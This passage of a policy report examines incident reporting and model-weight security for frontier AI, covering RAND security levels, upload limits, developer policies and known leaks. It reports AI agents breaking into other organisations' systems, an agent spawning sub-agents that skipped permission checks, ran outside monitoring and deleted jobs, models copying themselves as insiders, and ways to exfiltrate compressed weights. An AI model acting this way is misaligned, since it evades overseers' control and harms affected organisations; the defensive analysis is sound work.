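Responsible Care, a similar scheme that the US chemical industry created after the Bhopal disaster, had weaker sanctions and did worse. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the scheme. At the time, it had no outside inspections and no real penalties for members that ignored its rules. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement looks closer to this early version of Responsible Care than to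 INPO, because the Forum does not publicly describe any inspections or grades.

### Breach notices and cyber threats

Data breach disclosure laws offer a better test, because US states adopted them at different times. These laws require an organisation that loses personal data to tell the people affected. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared complaints to the Federal Trade Commission across states from 2002 to 2009, allowing for fixed differences between states and for national trends. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

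The benefit is modest, and an earlier version of the study, with data up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. The true effect could be larger if the laws also made victims more likely to complain. The study does not show how much of the improvement came from individuals protecting themselves and how much from companies improving their security to avoid an embarrassing notice.

Unlike the state AI laws, these laws require notice to the victims. Hugging Face and the Australian government needed to hear from OpenAI directly, but an ordinary breach law would not have ensured this. It puts the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data, which may not know about the intrusion, and not on the developer whose agent broke in.

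Cybersecurity also has the closest equivalent to information sharing among AI developers. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the Department of Homeland Security runs an automated exchange of threat indicators, such as the addresses of malicious websites. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major federal contributor dropped out. The law's protections against lawsuits were in force throughout, but they were not enough to maintain the volume of sharing. An earlier review by the inspector general found that many indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them.

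Industries also run their own sharing centres, but these are hard to evaluate because they are confidential. The best outside study may be *Helping Hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022), which followed a coalition of more than 4,000 volunteers who shared information about online threats during the Covid-19 pandemic. The coalition mostly collected information that commercial sources already had. Existing detection systems had already detected 58% of the web domains on its blocklist when the coalition listed them, but only 25% of the domains related to Covid-19, which was the coalition's focus. This suggests that sharing adds most when it concentrates on a new kind of threat, which supports the Frontier Model Forum's decision to limit its agreement to a few categories.

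Since the 2015 law lapsed in autumn 2025, Congress has renewed it through short extensions attached to spending laws, one of which ran only to 30 September 2026. Protection beyond that date depends on another extension. A company deciding whether to build a permanent sharing programme has good reason to want longer-lasting protection.

### Would the same methods work for frontier AI?

Protecting reporters seems to matter in every industry where sharing has worked well, but it would be harder in AI. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but there are too few frontier developers for one company to stay anonymous. Having few companies is less of a problem for peer review, since INPO never relied on anonymity among its members. Companies in a small group can visit one another's sites and notice when one of them contributes nothing.

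The aviation system also protects individuals, who do not need their airline's permission to report. OpenAI's framework lets any employee flag a case, but management decides what to disclose outside the company. A confidential channel to an outside body might have brought the worrying observations from May to someone who understood them. The channel would have to protect model details as well as names, and companies would reasonably want a say in who reads the reports.

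The case for change is strongest for near misses. The agents' activity in May harmed hardly anyone, but it was the best available warning of the attack in July. Aviation gives some support to the Frontier Model Forum's preference for voluntary channels, because NASA's system is voluntary. However, pilots report partly because the FAA can punish them and offers to waive the penalty if they report. A developer that faces no penalty for a near miss gains little from such an offer, which strengthens the case for fining companies that conceal serious incidents.

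Reporting also works only if someone is ready to receive the reports. OpenAI's notice to Australia sat unread for more than a day in an inbox for tips from the public, and took nine days to reach senior officials. An agreed list of round-the-clock contacts would be an easy improvement. Analysing the reports is harder, because it requires people who understand frontier models and whom rival companies will trust with their secrets. METR and Redwood showed that outsiders can do this work, but they did it at OpenAI's invitation and on its terms.

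A body like INPO would suit AI less well than nuclear power because AI developers compete directly. When nuclear operators founded INPO, most were local monopolies, and each knew that another accident could turn the public against all of them. AI developers share that motive to cooperate, but a detailed review of a rival's research systems could reveal how it trains its models. INPO survived the arrival of competition in many US electricity markets from the late 1990s, which is mildly encouraging. However, a power company gains much less of an advantage from knowing how a competitor runs its reactors safely than an AI developer would from knowing how a competitor trains its models.

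Some dangers produce more events to learn from than others. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of agent runs, so developers probably have plenty of minor misbehaviour to study. Collecting these incidents across the industry could show which safeguards keep failing and whether a new model behaves worse than the last. By contrast, no AI-assisted attack has yet killed thousands of people, and no model has permanently escaped human control.

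For such events, reports can help only if smaller failures resemble the larger ones. The near miss at Davis-Besse was a good guide to Three Mile Island because the two reactors had similar designs and failed in much the same way. AI models change within months, and OpenAI expects that future incidents may look different from the attack on Hugging Face. A reporting system could therefore work well for rogue agents and still give no warning of the first AI-assisted pandemic. For that, governments would have to rely on tests of what models can do.

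## What has to be protected from theft, and what would protection take?

Reporting and testing depend on the developer still controlling its model. A thief who copies a model can run it where no company or government is watching, so information security has to prevent the theft. Developers hold several things worth stealing, and protecting one does not protect the others.

### What a thief would gain

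The weights are the most valuable single target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost, but still needs computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

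A stolen copy also runs without the developer's safeguards. The company cannot filter its answers, watch for suspicious requests or close the thief's account, and the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The company cannot undo the theft either, because nobody can recall a file that has been copied and passed on. Citing models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time. A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but the danger lasts longer, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after its maker has replaced it.

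Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, help a thief build models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues note in another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. That training would have required large computers, data and skilled engineers. A terrorist group would therefore gain more from stealing weights, while a state or a rival company might gain more from stealing methods.

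Training data is less exclusive, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it. Tampering is probably a greater worry here than copying. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strictest level of protection, warns that attackers could use the data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

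A thief can learn from the results of dangerous-capability tests which model is worth stealing and which prompts bring out its most harmful abilities. Some results are useful to an attacker even without the model. For example, a thief who stole Anthropic's list of the unrepaired software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found could have used it to attack that software.

Access to an unreleased model is worth less to a thief than a copy of its weights, because the company can cut off access once it notices the intrusion. But the intruder may reach a version with fewer safeguards than the public one, or collect enough of the model's answers to train an imitation (distillation). Thiergart and colleagues expect internal models to become more valuable as AI takes over AI research. A company may then gain more from having its best model do research than from selling access to it.

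RAND concentrated on the weights partly because they are easier to protect than other information about a model, such as its architecture. The weights are very large files, and most people who use a model never need to read them. An engineer can memorise the architecture, and many more employees have to know it.

### How RAND graded protection

The researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six national security officials and six security experts from industry. They then listed the ways someone could steal weights. They included a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts said that it had happened but that the evidence was secret.

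RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine categories: unauthorised physical access (7), AI-specific attacks (5), human intelligence (5), running unauthorised code (4), compromising existing credentials (4), undermining the access control system (4), bypassing the main security system (3), nontrivial access to data or networks (3) and supply chain attacks (3). It classes only 15 of these as ordinary digital cybersecurity, so a company with excellent digital security could still lose its model weights to a bribed employee or a dishonest supplier.

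Experts then rated how likely five kinds of attacker were to succeed with each route against a company with ordinary security. RAND used their ratings to decide which defences belonged at each of its five security levels.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Multi-factor login, basic encryption of the weights |
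| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | Outside security reviews, tracking of copies of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists and company insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outbound data, a security team of about 100, four layers |
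| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND is more cautious about this level than about the other four, which it defines by the attacks a system can "likely" stop. It defines SL5 by the attacks a system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop.

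The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND's ratings are its judgement of where opinion centred, not a calculated average, so the ratings for the upper levels are best read as informed guesses.

The ratings are also more than two years old. RAND asks for four layers of defence at SL4 partly because state hackers have large stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about. Criminals with a model like Mythos Preview could now build such a stock too, so SL3 defences probably stop fewer criminals than they would have in 2024.

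### What the main defences stop

The simplest defence is to give fewer people and machines access to the weights. A spy could bribe, threaten or trick any employee who can copy them, and the company may forget to protect some of the copies. At SL3, RAND suggests keeping the weights in a few central places and letting no more than 20 people make copies, though larger groups could work with the weights under restrictions. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit all authorised access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

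Most staff can use a model through a hardened interface, which lets them send it questions and receive answers without direct access to the file of weights. This prevents an insider, or a hacker with an insider's password, from simply copying the file. Such interfaces are harder to design than they sound. Even a function that returns a single weight is unsafe, because a program could call it repeatedly until it had them all. The interfaces also make some research harder, including some meant to make models safer, because popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights.

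Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running, when a computer normally has to hold them unencrypted. A protected part of the chip keeps the key, decrypts the weights and runs only approved code. An attacker who has taken over the rest of the server sees only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, although it was not ready for production use in 2024.

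Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on the server's main processor, which an attacker might control. Commercial designs are also not meant to stop someone who physically tampers with the chip. And an attacker might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to get data out.

Insider-threat programmes guard against theft by people who have legitimate access. They include background checks, monitoring, two-person approval for sensitive actions, and a way to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had seen concerning behaviour before the arrest. A trained spy would probably give fewer signs, so initial vetting matters more, but private companies cannot investigate applicants as thoroughly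 as a government can.

A model can also be an insider threat if it tries to copy itself or sabotage research. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the same defences to help, but their first draft contains none specifically for this. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a good reason to add some.

### Limiting how much data can leave

Because model weights are so large, limiting how much data can leave a data centre can help protect them even after an intruder has taken over the servers. Ryan Greenblatt described this defence in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. If the hardware connecting the data centre to the outside world can carry only a fixed amount of data each day, an intruder cannot send out more than that over the network.

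Suppose a model's weights consist of one trillion numbers, called parameters, and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). If the company limits outbound data to 1 GB a day, a thief would need 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, to copy the whole file. By then the company would probably have replaced the model, and its security staff would have had plenty of time to notice the theft.

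A thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only four bits per parameter. It also warns that a fraction of the weights, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, because many models use different parts of their weights for different inputs. Brown and Mazeika estimate in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that thieves could compress weights by up to 16 times with little loss.

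The table applies these possibilities to the one-terabyte model. Its last column uses a stricter limit, RAND's example for SL4, which caps the data leaving in a year at 5% of the size of the weights.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 1 GB a day | Time at 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 1,000 GB | 1,000 days | 20 years |
| Copy with four bits per parameter | 500 GB | 500 days | 10 years |
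| A quarter of the weights, at four bits | 125 GB | 125 days | 2.5 years |
| Full copy compressed 16 times | About 63 GB | About 63 days | 15 months |

RAND therefore advises developers to set the limit as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. In this example, the limit would be 5 GB a year, and even the most compressed copy would take more than 12 years to steal.

But the same connection also carries the model's answers to customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. A limit high enough for that traffic would let a thief take the example model in about a day, while a limit of 1 GB a day would block 99.9% of the text.

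A reader replied to Rinberg and colleagues that someone would surely notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. This is a good objection to the one-day figure. To avoid notice, a thief would have to use only the spare capacity the company keeps for busy periods. If that were 10 GB a day, an uncompressed copy would take 100 days, but a copy compressed 16 times would take about six.

Developers can lower the limit by sending less data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary language compresses much better than weights do, so a company could compress its legitimate traffic and leave less capacity for smuggling out weights. It also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which would write the full replies and send the stronger model questions that need only very short answers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written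 reasoning before an answer leaves the protected area.

Images and other media take up far more space than text, so *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) proposes putting the language model on separate servers from those that assemble the final output. The company could then tightly limit how much data passes between them, even if customers receive large files.

A thief might also disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary model answers. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a model's work and output are fairly predictable, which helps defenders, but attackers can hide among an enormous number of requests. A limit on network traffic also would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device.

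RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outbound data. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic suggests that a strict limit could work well for an unreleased model that only employees use, but would be much harder to apply to a product with hundreds of millions of customers. Anthropic has adopted upload limits, according to Rinberg.

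Realistic limits on data volume would not protect algorithmic secrets, because some of the most important ones can be stated in a few sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that such a secret could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Their paper lists 44 attack routes for these secrets and defines five security levels to match those for weights. Its main defence is compartmentalisation, which means telling each employee only what their work requires. The highest levels could also involve restricting researchers' travel and communication.

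Compartmentalisation could make accidents more likely. Before the attack on Hugging Face, warning signs from one team at OpenAI failed to reach the leaders who needed them. Stricter secrecy between teams would make such failures more common unless safety staff could see information from all of them.

### Reaching the highest levels

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It expected some of the necessary work to take years and to require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It wants them to finish the slow preparations early enough that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

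The task force's first draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, therefore concentrates on buildings, chips, staff and other things that take years to arrange. Developers would train and use their most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would be kept in even more isolated "weight enclaves" within that network, which would run only tested and signed code and have a hardware limit on outbound data. The surrounding rooms would have shielding against radio leaks, no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times.

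A company could not easily sell access to a model under these conditions, because the standard covers training, research and internal use, and the protected network has no public-facing parts. RAND had also said that developers needed more research before they could serve customers at SL5. SL5 therefore best suits a model that a company keeps for its own research or has not yet decided to release. If the company offered the model to the public, it would probably have to accept weaker protection for the copies that serve customers.

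The rules could also disrupt training. Developers may want to spread a large training run over several data centres, but each enclave must be in one building and may not have a direct network link to another enclave. Developers would have to move any transfer above the outbound limit on encrypted physical media, such as a hard drive. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make distributed training infeasible, and ask for evidence on whether a long-distance link could be safe enough. They are also unsure whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data.

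The best available cost estimate is very rough. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, puts full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars. It does not separate the cost of the security from that of the data centre, which would be expensive anyway. It also does not account for slower research, which might matter more than the money to a company in a close race.

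Nevo doubts that companies will pay for this security themselves. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not. Nevo wants the US Department of Defense or Department of Energy to build small prototype centres that can run models but not train them from scratch, followed by full-scale centres built jointly with industry. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about threats. The National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would also test important AI systems every three months by attacking them through unknown software flaws and physical break-ins.

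The government would own the full-scale centres, and public-private partnerships would operate them. That could give officials considerable control over who uses the models inside. Companies might reasonably hesitate to accept this after the government's abrupt restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Thiergart and colleagues leave more of the work to companies, but identify several things companies may be unable to do alone, most clearly vetting staff against infiltration by a foreign intelligence service. Government contractors can also buy encryption equipment certified to a higher standard and may be able to use a trusted chip-manufacturing programme. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares voluntary government help of this kind with three ways of enforcing common security standards.

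Chips may be the hardest part to speed up. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop, and that AI developers can influence them only while the supplier is still designing the chip. An AI developer that wants the missing protections by 2028 or 2029 therefore has to negotiate with chipmakers now, before it knows whether its models will need those protections.

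## How secure are frontier developers today, and who checks?

Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet withstand state hackers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders have a harder time judging how well the companies would withstand criminals or a dishonest employee. Developers keep many details secret because a full account of their defences would help thieves. The public evidence is therefore mostly written policies and cases where something went wrong.

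### Which attackers the companies plan for

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025 and found that all but one included measures to protect model weights. The policies vary a lot in precision. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table shows the policies in force at that time.

| Company | Policy | Attackers it plans for | What calls for more security |
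|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Most non-state attackers, but not insiders with access to the weights | Help with new weapons, or automated AI research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025; Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Describes controls and certificates instead | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement |
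| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Those in RAND's SL2 to SL4 | SL2 for weapons and hacking, SL3 for speeding up AI research, SL4 for automating it |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Names none | "High" or "critical" risk |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | A "motivated non-state actor" | States one general standard |

Anthropic is the most specific about which attackers it does not claim to stop. According to its February 2026 Risk Report, the "ASL-3" protections on its more dangerous models are meant to stop most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes state programmes that target the company, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders". These insiders include anyone with lasting access to systems that process the weights and anyone who can request temporary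 access, so the company does not claim to stop the employees best placed to steal a model. RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand company insiders, so Anthropic's claim falls somewhat short of that level.

The February report also lists ten controls, including limiting outbound data, requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights, and making privileged accounts re-authenticate every hour. Outsiders can't judge how well these controls work. In the August version, Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten but did not say which six.

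OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by several people. The company also says its security programme follows ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and undergoes SOC 2 Type II examinations, in which an accountant checks whether a company's stated controls worked over several months. These checks can catch sloppy practice, but they don't show whether a skilled spy could get in. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asked OpenAI to say which attackers it plans to withstand and to publish the results of practice attacks.

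Google DeepMind's policy uses RAND's security levels, which makes it easier to compare with other developers' policies. However, the company says that its adoption of these protections may depend on whether other companies adopt them too. Meta promised to protect a "critical" model from theft only as far as this was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". xAI said that its security was already good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor, but gave outsiders little information to check this.

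### Promises that changed

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days after the change. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument seems incomplete, because a single employee who put the weights online would give everyone an unguarded copy.

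The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, went further by separating what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The current version recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 once models can replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research, but Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone. The company reasons that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace.

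Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It also promises to delay if all its rivals with such models have strong protections and its own are worse. Both promises depend on Anthropic knowing a good deal about its rivals' progress and safeguards, which they may keep secret.

In May 2026 Anthropic also changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, from models that could "significantly help" attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the recommendation for SL4 might already apply.

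In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its analysis of the February rewrite, the research organisation GovAI judged that being honest about constraints was better than retaining promises the company would not keep. But it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and remains more protective than the rival. The framework also requires safeguards during development for any model at its "Critical" level, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework did not yet specify them.

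That omission became important in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. The company tightened internal access, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Pausing can make a company fall behind its competitors, so the framework evidently still had some influence on OpenAI's decisions. The attack on Hugging Face a month earlier had also put pressure on OpenAI to act.

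Anthropic may not finish its planned security improvements before its models can automate AI research. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says such automation could plausibly be possible as soon as early 2027. Its target date for a major hardening of its systems is 1 July 2027, and it aims to complete only a "strong majority" of the listed improvements by then.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that, to speed up that work, the company postponed a study of how it would operate under extreme security, from May to September 2026. The company also doubted that isolated networks, which are central to the draft SL5 standard, would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had not concentrated on the physical security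 that isolation would also require.

### What has gone wrong

The known failures at these companies mostly involved documents or access to running models.

| Case | What got out | Time to discovery | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | Details of AI designs from staff discussions | Not public | Staff and board in April 2023, the public in July 2024 |
| Google engineer Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | More than 1,000 files on AI chips and computing systems | About 19 months from the first upload | The FBI by January 2024, the public in March 2024 |
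| xAI key posted on GitHub, 2025 | Possible access to private models | Still valid two months after the first warning | An outside security firm, then the press in May 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft documents, March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 unpublished items | Not public | The public, through Fortune |
| Anthropic's vendors, April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview and other models | Several weeks | The press in April, with a fuller account from Anthropic in August |

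The New York Times revealed the OpenAI case. The hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems, but not the systems where it builds and keeps its models. Executives did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They may have been right on both points, but nobody outside the company had a chance to check.

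According to US prosecutors, Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China. Google found the earlier uploads only after learning that he had presented himself as the head of a start-up at a Beijing investor conference. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files would have helped someone build the computing systems used to train models, and they were far too small for an upload limit to stop.

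Anthropic's March leak was an accident. According to VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic's Reported 'Mythos' Leak Exposed an Unreleased Model*, Fortune found that the company had left draft material about Mythos in publicly accessible cloud storage. Digital Applied reports a second security incident at the company within five days.

In April, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. This was probably the unauthorised access to Mythos that Bloomberg reported that month. Anthropic learned of the access only through an outside tip, and cut it off within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights or customer data and did not breach Anthropic's core networks.

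Anthropic found a longer failure on the same vendor platforms, where the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted only by outside vendors, had about 133 million exchanges with unfiltered models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it admitted that before April 2026 a would-be attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. Access to the unfiltered models would have given that person much of what a thief would want from stolen weights.

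An outside partner was also involved when Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. That partner built the evaluations in all four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic now requires partners to meet conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards. OpenAI planned to provide "recommended" security controls for outside testing of Astra, which sounds weaker than a requirement.

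Anthropic's own staff can also create security gaps. One employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and ran outside the company's monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. Anthropic believes the agent deleted them by mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had copied a file instead, Anthropic might not have noticed.

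### Why the lack of a known theft is weak evidence

As of December 2026, no hacker or spy is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. The leaks of Meta and Mistral models that RAND counted came from people the companies had given copies to.

This absence is weak evidence that states have not stolen models. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice, and a state would want to use a stolen model quietly. A company that did notice might keep it private, as OpenAI did with the forum intrusion. California's SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft unless someone was hurt.

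Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a state stole a frontier model last year, and a 20% chance that such a theft would have become public by now. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 8%. The absence of known cases is stronger evidence against theft by amateurs, who would be more likely to boast about a stolen model or post it online.

### Who checks now

Companies mostly check themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. But the law sets no minimum level of security and does not provide for inspections, so a company that promises little can easily comply.

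The EU's code of practice goes further, requiring signatories to name the kinds of attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and to adopt measures that meet this goal. Signatories must also give the EU AI Office their full framework, so officials may know which attackers OpenAI plans for even if the public does not. Anthropic signed the code too, but its exclusion of insiders with access to the weights seems to conflict with the requirement to cover insiders. The code does not expressly require protection against states, and it exempts models that are less capable than at least one model anyone can download.

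Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but this covers only whether the company followed its procedures. It must get a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, has also been able to demand a review, but it had not done so by August.

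Outside scrutiny has proved useful. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. By contrast, Anthropic's own February report overlooked the vendor platforms, and the company later raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Its reports seem unusually frank, but they can cover only the problems the company has found.

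Employees are another check, but security restrictions can limit what they see. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 people. The change makes leaks less likely, but fewer employees will be able to spot a false claim.

Politicians can question developers, but they may not get answers. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether it told governments, affected parties or the public about its models' break-ins. Anthropic (2026) itself proposed stronger rules in June, which would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights out of the company as a critical safety incident and so close the largest gap in SB 53. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for every frontier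 developer to hire an independent evaluator who publishes a review.

### Four ways to organise the checking

Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied seven US systems of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and conducted 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They then sketched and rated four arrangements for AI.

| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
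|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The strictest arrangement would need an act of Congress. A new institute in the Commerce Department would sort developers by risk, approve their security plans, inspect them and try to break into their systems. It could impose rising penalties and suspend a company's operations. RAND considers this the best way to protect against state attackers, because it would cover every developer of high-risk models. But the rules could be expensive, favour large companies over small ones, and slow American developers while Chinese competitors faced no similar limits.

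Under the second arrangement, the government would buy AI only from authorised developers. It would extend FedRAMP, the existing programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, and outside assessors would audit the companies. The government could set this up through purchasing rules, without a new law. But a developer could avoid the requirements by giving up federal business, so officials could not make them too strict. The requirements would also depend on how sensitive the government's data and uses were, so they might do little to protect an unreleased model that no agency buys, even though such a model may be the one most worth stealing.

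An industry consortium could instead write the standards, send in outside auditors and publish a list of certified companies. Companies might follow rules more willingly if they had helped to write them, and their engineers know what is practical. But joining would be voluntary, and the main penalty would be embarrassment. Nuclear operators' peer inspections were backed by a regulator that could shut a plant down, and an AI consortium might not have that backing.

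Under the fourth arrangement, which is closest to current practice, companies would choose their own security and the government would help with standards, intelligence about attackers, staff vetting and practice attacks. RAND expects this to improve security only in some areas and only at companies that choose to take part.

These ratings are judgements about rough outlines, not measurements. RAND does not present the seven existing systems as models to copy. It says the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers expect frontier AI to become. If they expect catastrophic harm, the case for government enforcement is much stronger.

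Practice attacks by government teams would probably be the quickest way to test companies' security claims, because they show whether defences work, not just whether they exist. An agency could tell the public whether a company had stopped the attack without revealing how. But if the tests were voluntary, the companies with the weakest security would have the most reason to refuse.

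## How much extreme risk would better security remove, and at what cost?

A practice attack can show whether a developer's defences work, but not how much danger they prevent, because that depends on what a thief could get instead. If anyone can download a similar model six months later, stopping the theft delays the danger by six months.

### What theft changes

Supporters of strong security argue that theft gives a dangerous model to people who will not restrain it. They add that theft shortens the lead a careful developer could use to take precautions, and makes any agreed slowdown hard to maintain.

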